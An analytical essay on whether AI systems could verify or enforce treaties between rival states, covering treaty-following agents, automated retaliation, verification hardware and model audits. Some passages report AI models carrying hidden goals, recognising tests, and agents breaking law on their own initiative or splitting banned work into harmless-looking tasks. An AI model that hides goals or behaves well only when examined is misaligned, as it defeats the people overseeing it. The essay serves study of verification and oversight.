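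Automatic execution has caused trouble even on the ledger. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, to take cryptocurrency worth about $50 million. The program had done what its code allowed. Most of Ethereum's users then chose to override the result by adopting a revised ledger that returned the money.

In the 1990s, Stansfield Turner, a former head of the CIA, proposed a physical version of escrow for nuclear weapons. The United States would move warheads to storage far from their missiles and invite Russian observers to count them, in the hope that Russia would do the same. The observers could have raised the alarm if the Americans took the warheads back, but could not have prevented it. Turner's scheme would have made breakout take longer and left the response to governments.

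Omohundro wants to extend automatic execution to physical equipment through provable contracts, which he and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 2023. The contract states its rules in a formal mathematical language. An AI system must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action satisfies the rules, and the contract carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof may take great skill, but checking one is easy, and Omohundro cites a checker with only 708 lines of code. D would have to trust only the proof checker and the hardware it runs on, not R's AI.

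A provable contract could suit a rule such as a cap on the number of operations in a training run, if every chip needed the checker's permission. It would suit D and R's weapons ban much less well, because somebody would have to define a prohibited weapons project mathematically, and a proof would show only that the proposed action was legal according to the contract's model of the world. Omohundro also concedes that hardware is much harder to secure when an adversary physically possesses it, as R would.

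### An agent that refuses to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, instead proposes AI agents that interpret an agreement written in ordinary legal language. An "AI-guiding treaty" limits the agents' obedience to their government and may come with supporting institutions such as a tribunal. The idea extends "law-following AI", an earlier proposal for agents that obey domestic law.

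Suppose R's defence ministry tells an agent to order equipment for a laboratory. The agent would first check whether the goal, or any step towards it, might breach the treaty. It would then find the relevant clause and consider plausible readings of it. If the text was unclear, it could consult tribunal rulings or other international law. Finally, it would estimate the chance that placing the order would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance exceeded a limit, which the treaty itself might set. A full legal analysis of every action would be slow and expensive, so agents could use rules of thumb in routine cases or reuse earlier analyses.

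The proposal responds to what it calls the "henchmen" problem. An AI agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty without being ordered to, because it judged that doing so would help. The government could then deny responsibility. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press, or fear prosecution and foreign sanctions, but these restraints would hardly affect such agents. *Treaty-Following AI* also cites experiments in which people who delegated tasks to machines found ways to induce cheating without explicitly asking for it, and the machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

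This would create a commitment problem even for an honest government. If R's agents attacked D's networks on their own initiative, D could not tell whether R had ordered the attack and might assume that it had. R would have no good way to prove that it meant to keep the treaty. Agents that could not act as henchmen would remove that source of doubt.

A treaty works as a technical limit on what a treaty-following AI agent will do, much like the written specifications that AI companies already use to shape their models' behaviour. The agent does not have to respect the law or fear punishment to comply. Negotiators could also write longer and more detailed treaties than human officials could easily apply, with separate rules for individual military bases or data centres.

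### Who interprets the treaty

One option is for agents to apply the ordinary rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. These require interpreters to read the words in good faith, in context, and in light of the treaty's purpose. Interpreters must also consider later agreements between the parties and how the parties have applied the treaty. If the meaning is still obscure, they may consult the negotiating records.

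AI systems can already produce respectable legal arguments. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that anonymous AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup moot court, a student competition in international law, earned average to superior scores, though judges found their substantive analysis weak. In other tests, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying unwritten international law but did not follow it. The models relied on general sources, such as reports from non-profit groups, instead of evidence of what governments do and what they believe the law requires.

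A state could also try to corrupt the evidence. A pro-Russian network of websites has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models, and in one set of tests leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. R could similarly flood the internet with false accounts of how governments had applied the treaty. The proposal suggests that agents consult only authenticated records.

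Partiality is harder to prevent by design. Government lawyers often look for a defensible reading that favours their side, whereas a judge looks for the best one. According to the proposal, states probably would not deploy agents that disregarded their interests. D's agents and R's agents might then read the same clause differently and each believe that its own side was complying.

The second option is a treaty with its own rules of interpretation and a tribunal whose rulings bind the agents. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance. This would limit biased readings, but D and R would first have to agree on the judges, and the tribunal's rulings might drift from what they intended.

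### Who answers for the agent

Under current international law, it is unclear whether a state is responsible when one of its AI agents breaks a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* considers making agents legal persons in international law but rejects the idea because it would separate the agent from the state, which the treaty is meant to bind.

The proposal's preferred approach is to attribute an agent's conduct to the government that deploys it, under rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. An agent might count as part of the state because it depends completely on the state's computers and instructions, or because the state controls its operations. A government can also adopt an agent's conduct as its own. However, the Commission's commentary requires an act of a state to involve "some action or omission by a human being or group." According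 to the proposal, the human decision to deploy and instruct the agent may be enough, but the treaty should settle the question explicitly.

A clear rule would also close a loophole. Without one, an AI agent might reason that a treaty doesn't apply to it because treaties bind states and it is neither a state nor a state official.

### Fewer inspections, or different ones?

*Treaty-Following AI* claims that these agents would allow states to rely on less pervasive and intrusive human inspections, which would ease the transparency-security tradeoff. If D knew that every agent in R refused to violate the treaty, it would not need to monitor the instructions R's officials gave them.

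D would first have to know that every agent in R was of this kind and stayed that way after each update. The proposal acknowledges this problem and suggests remedies that include checking that approved models have not changed, measuring energy use in data centres, and connecting agents to a certified server that audits their legal judgements. All of these are forms of inspection, and they would involve computers that R also uses for intelligence and military planning.

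Suppose R runs a million agents and D can test 300 at random. If 1% of the agents are lawless, D has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten are lawless, the chance is 0.3%, and D would have to test about a quarter of all the agents to reach 95%. Ten agents might be enough to help a small weapons team. R could also keep those ten off the list D samples from.

The proposal argues that states would struggle to hide data centres, which is plausible for large ones. But Omohundro notes that developers can distil powerful models into small ones that run on consumer devices. R could also divide the weapons project among treaty-following agents so that each task looked harmless. *Treaty-Following AI* recognises that each agent might then judge its own part legal, even if the combined result was not.

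Finally, R's engineers could do the banned work themselves. Treaty-following agents would constrain a state little today, but more as it came to depend on AI for research and administration. According to the proposal, current agents are probably too brittle and unreliable for the scheme. So the scheme could reduce the need to monitor officials' orders, but it would add inspections of computers, and inspectors would still have to search for secret laboratories.

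### Automated retaliation

Nuclear deterrence has already raised the question of what a state gains and loses by giving up its discretion. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is doubtful because retaliating would not undo the damage and might bring more. A government that expected its rival to reason this way might hope to attack without being punished.

Herman Kahn, an American strategist, took the obvious remedy to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine that could destroy all human life and was connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off. The machine makes r, the chance of a response, equal to 1 and P, the penalty, as large as possible. Kahn still considered it unacceptable, because a single failure would kill too many people and nobody could intervene.

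The Soviet Union built a more limited system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later explained that the high command had to activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the high command failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Some Russian accounts describe a more automatic system, so its exact operation remains uncertain.

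Perimeter could have reduced the risk of a mistaken launch. Soviet leaders who were sure of retaliating even if they were killed had less reason to launch at the first warning, when they would have had only minutes to judge whether it was real. But they kept the system secret, so it could not deter rivals who did not know about it. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993.

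The danger of acting on a warning became clear on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system at a Soviet early-warning centre reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

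Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have dismissed the warning. A machine that required radar confirmation would have dismissed it too. The incident is therefore weak evidence that a person will always judge better than a machine, but it shows how easily a fixed rule based on the satellites alone could have started a war.

Suppose D and R each have a machine that unlocks their weapons factories when it detects a violation, and each has a 1% chance per year of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in thirty years is about 45%. A false alarm in D's machine could spread, because R's machine would detect that D had started building and unlock R's factories in turn. If an officer on each side stopped nine out of ten false alarms, the chance would fall to about 6%. But the officers might also hesitate over real violations, and a rival that expected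 this would be harder to deter.

An advanced AI might notice, as Petrov did, that an attack with five missiles made little sense. It would then be using judgement, so R could no longer predict its response by reading a rule. The same is true of an agent that interprets a treaty in good faith. In both cases, discretion moves from officials to a machine, whose decisions R may find harder to predict or influence.

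The harm from an error also depends on whether anyone can undo the response. People could unlock a chip that was locked by mistake, but nobody could have recalled missiles launched by mistake through Perimeter.

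## Whether an impartial enforcer would remove the commitment problem

Suppose D and R had an enforcer without the faults described so far. Its detectors work, it responds every time, and it reads the treaty as both governments meant it. Here is the argument that this enforcer would solve their commitment problem.

1. The enforcer can see violations and tell who committed them.
2. It can make cheating cost more than it gains.
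3. It will do so predictably and impartially.
4. Neither state can disable it or work around it.
5. The two states can agree on terms for it to enforce.

Each state then does better by keeping its promise than by breaking it, so the promises become credible.

The argument also holds only if both governments believe these premises. An enforcer that would stop R does not help in a crisis if D's leaders doubt that it would, because they decide whether to attack based on what they expect. Mistaken beliefs can also create danger. Guest (2026) warns that rivals who see American AI development as a severe threat might take extreme preventive action against the United States, even if AI could never shift the balance of power enough to pose such a threat.

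### How strong the enforcer must be

In the two-period example, D attacked because R would never leave it more than 0.4 in the second period, so peace was worth at most 1.4 to D, while war was worth 1.5. If an enforcer guarantees D 0.5 in the second period and D takes the whole prize in the first, peace gives D 1.5, as much as war. R gets 0.5, which is better than the 0.3 it could expect from war now.

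R would still be tempted to fight in the second period, when fighting would give it 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the enforcer must cut R's return from fighting by at least 0.1. It could double R's cost of war, lower R's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.6, or seize a deposit worth 0.1 that R could not recover by winning.

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total military strength, and R has 7 units to D's 3 in the second period. An enforcer that always fought beside the victim would need about 1.7 units, less than a quarter of R's strength, to lower R's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.6. It would need less strength than an enforcer that had to defeat any violator alone, because D would also be fighting.

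An enforcer this small is enough only if power shifts modestly. If a new weapon would raise R's chance of winning to 0.95, the enforcer would need about 5.8 units by the same calculation, and it would have to survive the weapon itself. If R expected a response only one time in five, the enforcer would have to cut R's return by 0.5 instead of 0.1.

The terms of the deal matter just as much. R would prefer peace to an immediate war as long as D's guaranteed share in the second period was below 0.7. But if that share were close to 0.7, R would gain almost 0.3 by fighting later, and the enforcer would need about 7.5 units to prevent it, which is more than R has. So how much D demands partly determines whether the enforcer can be a minor power or must be the strongest one.

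### Preventive war, first strikes and sources of power

An enforcer that guarantees D's share of the prize removes the reason for preventive war, because R can no longer use its growing strength to take more. Most arms control treaties only limit weapons, while the parties' economies go on growing at different rates. Suppose D's chance of winning would fall to 0.3 if R built the new weapon and to 0.5 if it did not. Enforcing a ban on the weapon would then be enough to prevent an attack, since D has no reason to attack at 0.5. But if R's economic growth alone would reduce D's chance to 0.3, D would attack even if the enforcer policed the ban perfectly.

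An impartial enforcer would reduce the commitment problem that first-strike advantages create. In the gunslinger example, D needed a share of at least 0.6 and R would leave it at most 0.5. If the enforcer took 0.05 from whoever struck first, both would accept a share of 0.55 for D, and a larger penalty would make more divisions acceptable. But the enforcer would have to know who struck first, which might be unclear after a cyber attack, and be able to collect the penalty after the attacker had won. A government planning a surprise attack would also have good reason to attack the enforcer.

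The enforcer would also help when states bargain over something that is a source of power. If a reliable outsider had guaranteed the rest of Finland in 1939, the Finns could have given up their islands with less fear of the next demand. The enforcer would make Powell's lottery over an indivisible prize workable too, because the loser could no longer attack. But the enforcer would itself be a source of power, so a state that accepted a smaller enforcer, or gave its rival more say over the rules, would be weaker in every later negotiation. The enforcer could not solve this part of the commitment problem by guaranteeing its own future rules unless the two states first agreed on those rules.

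### Why a binding deal is harder to negotiate

Good enforcement can make an agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats cooperation as two problems in sequence. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, then enforce the one they chose, which he models as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because the threat of retaliation deters cheating. Fearon accepts this but points out that a long future also makes the terms matter more, so each state has an incentive to hold out for better ones.

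Suppose D and R disagree over whether D's share should be 0.5 or 0.6 a year, and each loses 0.1 to extra arms spending for every year without a deal. If a deal would last only one year, a government that waited a year for better terms would lose as much as it gained. If an enforcer guaranteed the deal for thirty years, the better terms would be worth an extra 3, while ten years of waiting would lose only 1. Both governments might then hold out for years, each hoping that the other would give way. A machine that enforced the terms permanently would make the better terms worth even more.

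Fearon suggests that this explains the early Cold War arms race better than theories that focus on cheating. The Baruch Plan supports him only in part, because Washington and Moscow disagreed about enforcement as well as about who would give up what, and when. Baruch wanted penalties that no veto could block.

Enforcement can be a bigger obstacle than bargaining. Drezner (2000) found that economic sanctions imposed jointly by several countries failed because private traders evaded them and governments that had agreed to them backed out. An enforcer would have helped these coalitions. But countries that impose sanctions together usually share an opponent, while D and R would be settling the balance of power between themselves, so their case is probably closer to Fearon's.

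### Causes of war that the enforcer would not touch

An enforcer that only punishes violations does nothing about private information, the other main cause of war in Fearon's earlier work. Russia's leaders in 1904 underestimated Japan's army, and no penalty for breaking a treaty would have corrected that mistake. A trusted verifier might have corrected it by reporting the likely result of a war without revealing the Japanese plan. But military records could not have shown the verifier how much Japan's leaders were willing to lose, and governments that gain from bluffing would try to exclude it.

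D and R could also keep their weapons ban but fight over a border or an ally with their remaining weapons. The losing side would then have the strongest motive to break the ban. A third country that had never signed could build the weapon and alarm them both. And some leaders may gain from a war that harms their country, for instance because it distracts the public from failures at home.

Designers could respond by widening the enforcer's mandate to cover borders, alliances and countries that had not joined. Each extension would bring the enforcer closer to Bostrom's singleton and give governments more to bargain over before it could start work.

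### Evidence from human guarantors

No machine has ever enforced a security agreement between states, but outside powers have often guaranteed peace settlements within countries. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) examines 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Only 20% ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. Walter attributes the difference to a commitment problem. States can keep their armies to defend themselves after a war, but the two sides in a civil war have to merge into one country with one army, so each has to give up its weapons while the other might still attack.

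Seventeen of the 41 wars had serious peace talks. In six of them an outside power guaranteed the settlement, and all six settlements lasted at least five years, which was Walter's test of success. Only two of the other eleven wars ended in a settlement that lasted that long. If guarantees made no difference, the probability of so sharp a division would be about 1 in 440. The two settlements that lasted without a guarantee, in Colombia and Yemen, also fit her theory, because the rivals there had no organised armies of their own to disband.

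According to Walter, a credible guarantor needs a reason of its own to keep its promise, enough force to punish either side, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops on the ground. In Zimbabwe in 1979, the rebels signed only after Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops there until a new government was in place. Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, later called the troops' presence "really vital".

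Not every guarantee had to be strong. The outside guarantee for Sudan's 1972 settlement was little more than a promise by the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, to protect returning rebels. But the treaty also gave the south its own regional government and half of the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 settlement had few such provisions, and 14,000 American troops backed it. Walter finds that detailed power-sharing can partly replace outside force, though she thinks a settlement still needs some guarantee. Later research described in *Mediated War and Civil War* finds that peace may also last longer where the parties carry out their power-sharing plans.

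These results may reflect selection, because outside powers may offer guarantees only where peace is likely anyway. Walter tried to rule this out by looking at only the seventeen wars with talks, and the link between guarantees and success stayed almost as strong. This helps only a little, because guarantors could also have picked the most promising of those seventeen. Her case histories are better evidence. In Uganda in 1985 and Chad in 1979, the two sides had agreed on how to share power, but the peacekeepers they were counting on did not arrive as planned, and both agreements collapsed. Twenty years after Walter's article, Dwyer (2017) observed in *Window for Peace* that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about.

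Six cases is also a very small sample, and one of them is doubtful. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement, which depended on a mainly Syrian force of 30,000, as a success, but most historians say that Lebanon's civil war lasted until 1990. In *Committing to Peace*, Walter extended her study to 1992 and again found that civil wars rarely end in a settlement without active help from outsiders.

Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) studies the related question of whether peace lasts longer after a civil war when peacekeepers are present, using ceasefires from the civil wars of the 1990s. She found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, so a simple comparison understates their effect. After adjusting for this, she estimated that they reduce the risk of renewed war by more than half. She could adjust only for differences she could measure, but her result is more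 convincing than it would be if peacekeepers had chosen easy cases.

Fortna and Walter disagree about how outsiders help. Walter argues that observers achieve little without a promise of force behind them. Fortna found that missions with the consent of both sides did about as well as missions with authority to use force. She attributes much of their effect to work that involves no fighting, such as investigating incidents before they escalate and carrying messages between the two sides. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* also questions whether settlements need forceful guarantees. El Salvador's rebels disarmed in 1992 under a United Nations mission of observers and police that could not have stopped the army, and the peace held. Fortna and Walter may disagree partly because they chose different cases. Fortna studied peacekeepers who arrived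 after the fighting had stopped, while Walter studied guarantors who had to persuade armies to disband. If Fortna is right, a machine verifier could provide much of the benefit without any power to punish.

The civil war cases also weaken the premise that an enforcer must be impartial. Most of Walter's guarantors were not neutral. White Rhodesians, a small minority facing majority rule, seem to have felt safer because they thought Britain favoured them. An enforcer that favoured D, the side with more to fear from the future, might reassure it in the same way, but R would have to accept the bias while its own bargaining position was improving.

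A weapons ban would let D and R keep their armies, so by Walter's reasoning they need a guarantor less than rebels in a civil war do. They would need one much more under a plan for general disarmament such as Clark and Sohn's. The guarantors in Walter's study were generally much stronger than the parties they protected. No country is strong enough to play that role between the United States and China, so the two would have to create a guarantor themselves, and none of her cases shows whether rivals can do that.

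### Whether advanced AI could be the guarantor

*Freeing Thucydides*, a short online essay, makes the most direct case that AI could serve as the impartial enforcer. Its title refers to the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. The essay is explicitly speculative and credits the idea to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. It argues that an AI in control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely, and that no human institution can offer such guarantees. It compares giving an AI this control to the American states handing military power to a federal government.

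Rivals' AI systems could create this enforcer by training a successor together or by keeping it in joint custody. The rivals wouldn't need to be certain that it would behave as intended, because the deal would only have to be better than going to war or falling hopelessly behind. Leaders might gradually accept it as they relied on AI systems to run their economies and armed forces. Rivals with incompatible goals could also agree to a lottery with odds that reflected their relative strength.

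The essay predicts that this will end in a permanent singleton that holds all military power. It argues that governments able to reach one acceptable deal would rather settle the balance of power for good than leave it open to challenge. By the arithmetic for D and R, however, an enforcer much weaker than either state could be enough. Fearon's argument is also a reason to doubt a permanent settlement, since such a settlement would give each side the most to gain by holding out. The essay suggests that small agreements could come first and grow into larger ones. This would lower the stakes of each step, but a government that expected the first step to lead to the rest would bargain over it with the later steps in mind.

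Timing may be the more serious difficulty. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that faster technological change makes commitment problems worse, but expects the higher stakes to push governments towards a deal. A reader replies in the comments that governments might instead find the risk of losing intolerable and go to war. The D and R example supports this concern, because the enforcer has to make up for whatever part of the shift in power exceeds the waste of war. AI progress might provide a better enforcer, but it would also increase the amount the enforcer has to make up for, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

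The researcher Carl Shulman also thinks trust would be hardest to establish early on, when one country is far ahead in AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the rival can't judge the leader's system well at that stage, and the leader doesn't want to hand the system over because much of the leader's bargaining power comes from having it. Once AI science is mature, he said, rival countries could train their own systems from textbook knowledge and get advice they trusted. He suggested that the weaker country's AI could cross-examine the stronger one's, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. He also wants research to ensure that an AI built under a multinational agreement would not secretly serve one member.

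Shulman has also explained how governments might cooperate before any such system exists. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that strong evidence of AI systems planning a takeover would make each government more willing to hold back and more confident that its rivals would do the same. This would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, for which verification may be enough. He added that this might not last, because as safety work reduced the apparent danger to 1% or 0.1%, people would start treating it as zero and return to racing. States would then need enforcement, but would have less reason to accept it than when the danger seemed greatest.

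A further objection is that the ability to make binding commitments could also lead to conflict. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, which classifies the ways that advanced AI systems might bind themselves, notes that this ability would change the logic of conflict as well as cooperation. A state that can bind its machines to keep a promise can also bind them to carry out a threat. D might program its forces to attack unless the treaty guaranteed it at least 0.65 in the second period, while R programmed its own to reject any share for D above 0.55. War would follow, although both states would have preferred any share for D between 0.5 and 0.7, backed by a reliable enforcer, to war. The enforcer could forbid such threats only after D and R had agreed to it, but they would be most tempted to make them during negotiations.

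## How rivals could come to trust the same machine

An enforcer can deter D and R only if both already believe it will enforce the agreement. Neither has reason to believe this until the enforcer has a record, which it cannot build until they give it some power. Building the machine also shifts power. If D leads in AI and offers to build the enforcer, R cannot tell in advance whether the project will produce an honest enforcer or a weapon that serves D.

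In the earlier example, an honest enforcer left R with 0.5, while an immediate war was worth 0.3 to it. Suppose a machine secretly loyal to D would leave R with nothing. R's best time to act is before anyone switches the machine on, and it does better to fight then than to wait if it thinks the chance of secret loyalty is above 40%. If R could sabotage the data centre instead of starting a war, and expected 0.4 from doing so, any chance above 20% would be enough.

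Small steps would give R less reason to attack, because R would lose little from each one. But Powell's analysis of territorial concessions showed that a state can lose a great deal through a series of losses that each seem too small to fight over. R would therefore want each step to be reversible or to expose D equally.

D and R would also have to trust the hardware, the software and the model separately, because sound hardware can run unapproved software, and approved software can run a biased model. The hardware must work as designed, without hidden circuits. The software running on it must be the software they approved. The model must have acceptable dispositions, meaning that it would behave as agreed in situations nobody has tested.

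### One instrument, two suspicious owners

Nuclear inspectors faced the hardware problem with the information barriers that the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed under the Trilateral Initiative. The host and the inspectors both had to trust the device, but steps that reassured one side tended to alarm the other. If the inspectors took the device away to examine it, or the host kept it overnight, the other side would wonder what had been added.

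So that both sides could trust the device, the partners kept its electronics simple, shared the design, and tested it in front of both sides on plutonium whose properties everyone knew. Russian engineers at the Sarov weapons laboratory built such a system with American help and demonstrated it in 2009.

In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University took simplicity further by building an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II home computer. Nobody making that chip in the 1970s had a reason to sabotage a future warhead inspection. The processor has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, so either side can compare a specimen with the known layout.

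Examining a chip this way usually ruins it, so the two sides need spare units and a rule for choosing which to destroy. Suppose D supplies 100 devices and R picks 20 at random to take apart. If D has altered ten of the 100, R has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If D has altered only one, the chance is 20%, and R would have to destroy 90 devices to raise it to 90%.

Random selection therefore works well when cheating requires many altered units. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that it fails when one is enough, for instance when a single altered part inside a cluster would let an outsider read all the cluster's data. Installing the surviving units in random places can help. If D needs its one altered device at a particular site, the device has an 80% chance of escaping inspection and then a one-in-80 chance of landing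 there, so D succeeds 1% of the time. If any site would do, D succeeds 80% of the time.

Advanced AI chips are much harder to check than a 6502. They have tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them without destroying them. No one can prove that two such chips are identical, so taking one apart reveals little about another. Leading manufacturers would resist letting foreign inspectors watch production, because their methods are valuable secrets.

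Harack and colleagues suggest treating the AI chips as untrusted and surrounding them with simpler equipment, such as network monitors, which factories with older production lines could make while both sides watched. They think engineers might design and deploy this equipment in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to spread. They also recommend publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws, since even the United States and China might miss something on their own.

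### Checking which program is running

Some Nvidia chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine, that they have the latest security updates, and that a sealed part of the chip is running particular code, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. This is called attestation, and it depends on a secret key stored in the chip. A state that has the chip might extract the key and use it to forge any attestation.

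One remedy is to give neither state sole access. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, mutually verified data centre that D and R would inspect and guard together, preferably in a third country. Nothing would normally enter or leave without both states' consent. Each could review the code before it ran, but neither could see the other's data. If automated checks gave a doubtful result, human assessors could examine some of the data and report only a yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from far outside the building. The assessors would remember what they had seen, so in an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years afterwards.

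A machine judge could run in such a building, where neither state could quietly replace it. Harack and colleagues say construction could plausibly begin immediately, but they know of no publicly available solution to some of its security problems, and joint inspection would make these harder to solve. Cutting the building off from outside networks would protect its secrets but make it difficult to monitor. Each state might also insist on a right to destroy the computers if it feared a raid. That is tolerable if the machine is only a verifier, because its sudden shutdown would be a warning, but R could use the right to remove an enforcer just before breaking the ban.

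Another approach avoids shared chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that each government will trust only chips made in its own country. The design is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" because the two sides' equipment meets at optical parts that contain no electronics.

Suppose D is monitoring a data centre in R. A glass splitter divides the light in the building's fibre-optic cables and sends a copy of the traffic to a simple device that D made. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes but does not reveal the data. R checks the hash with its own equipment before letting it leave the building, and keeps the original records. Later, D chooses some hashes at random. R must bring the matching records into a sealed room, where each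 side's computer reruns the calculation. Only a verdict in an agreed format leaves the room.

If D checked 300 random calculations and found no violation, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% broke the rules. With 10,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.03%. That could be enough to enforce a ban on large-scale use of a forbidden model. But if a data centre answered 100 million requests a day, about 30,000 forbidden ones could still go undetected each day, which might be enough for a small weapons team. The method also works better for checking a finished model's answers than for checking training, since rerunning part of a training run could occupy much of a data centre.

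A failed check would also be ambiguous. Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a fault in the checking software. If the parties excuse mismatches as malfunctions, a cheater can use the same excuse, and if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants them to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but has not yet worked one out. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the draft's online version, adds that AI inspectors might raise so many false alarms that a cheater could persuade the other side to ignore them.

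D and R could extend the idea to a machine judge. Each would run a copy of the same model on its own chips, give it the same evidence, and accept a finding only if the two outputs matched. Engineers would have to make the model's calculations exactly repeatable, which they normally are not. Neither state would then need to trust the other's hardware or software, but both copies would share any flaw in the model.

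### What an audit of the model could show

A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. D and R could compare hashes to confirm that they had identical weights, but they would learn nothing from this about how the model would treat them.

Inspectors had a much easier task under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles than they would with an AI model. The banned SS-20 looked like the permitted SS-25 from outside, but it carried three warheads instead of one, so inspectors could tell them apart by their neutron readings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that a model's weights give no comparable outward sign that independent experts could check against an objective standard.

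Auditors can still find some hidden goals. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This suggests that D and R should both have full access to the model and its training records. However, the teams knew to look for worrying behaviour, and the researchers had planted one particular goal. A treaty auditor would have to show that the model had no hidden goal, and a failed search is weak evidence of that.

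Behavioural tests have a related weakness, since a model that recognised it was being tested might behave impartially only for its examiners. Also in 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish a test from real use, though less reliably than people could. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, or what it is inclined to do, and judge that current evaluations cannot measure propensities well enough for this purpose. They add that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out a model's full abilities.

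Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals could jointly build an "evaluations bot" to test a model without revealing its secrets. But D and R would then have to trust the bot, so they would still face the original problem. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar problem with secret tests, which would themselves need checking. While claiming to check R's model for compliance, D might test whether it recognised a certain camouflage pattern, and so learn about a weakness in R's forces. Harack and colleagues suggest using public tools to check secret tests, and involving neutral states whose experts could see more than either rival.

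The rivals could also require treaty-following behaviour in a written specification, and rerun parts of the training to confirm that a developer had used it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a reliable version of this could take from one to a hundred years to develop, with a question mark after the hundred. Rerunning the training confirms which process the developers followed, but not what kind of model it produced, which is what D and R want to know.

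### Swapping the parties

Impartiality is easier to test than most dispositions because it concerns pairs of cases. An examiner gives the machine a case file accusing R, then the same file with D and R swapped, and checks that the verdicts match.

Some verdicts will change by chance, so the examiner needs to check whether the changes favour one side. Suppose the machine judges 1,000 such pairs and its verdict depends on the name of the accused in 60 of them. If it is harsher to R in about 30 and to D in the other 30, it is unreliable but shows no sign of favouring either. If it is harsher to R in 45 and to D in 15, it is probably biased against R, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand tests.

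Researchers have found national bias in language models. In 2025 Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements, and varied the supposed author. Attributing a statement to a Chinese person lowered all four models' ratings, especially those from the model made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. D therefore could not assume that a model built in R would favour R, or the reverse.

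Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios in 2025. All seven treated countries differently to some degree, and they often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Bryan Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that models may also give different answers about who owns a disputed territory when asked in the languages of the rival claimants. An English-speaking and a Chinese-speaking official could therefore get different verdicts from the same AI treaty judge.

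None of these studies tested a model on treaty violations, and developers have released much better models since. But the studies show that swap tests can reveal unintended bias, which developers can then try to reduce.

A machine could pass the test and still be unfair in practice. Replacing the names in a file does little if the maps, equipment and style of the documents still identify R, so examiners would have to rewrite the evidence as well. If D has better satellites, the machine will also receive more true accusations against R than against D, and will find against R more often even if it judges the evidence impartially. Finally, a test with invented cases may not predict what a model would do in a crisis, particularly if the model can tell invented cases from real ones.

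### From advice to limited execution

Since no audit can settle the matter beforehand, D and R could increase the machine's authority in stages and collect evidence at each one.

| Stage | The machine's role | Evidence to collect before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Suggests sites and questions to each side's analysts | Whether its suggestions lead to real discoveries |
| Parallel running | Reaches its own findings beside human inspectors, with no legal effect | Missed violations, false accusations and results of swap tests |
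| Binding findings | Decides whether a violation occurred, subject to appeal | Whether the losing side accepts adverse findings |
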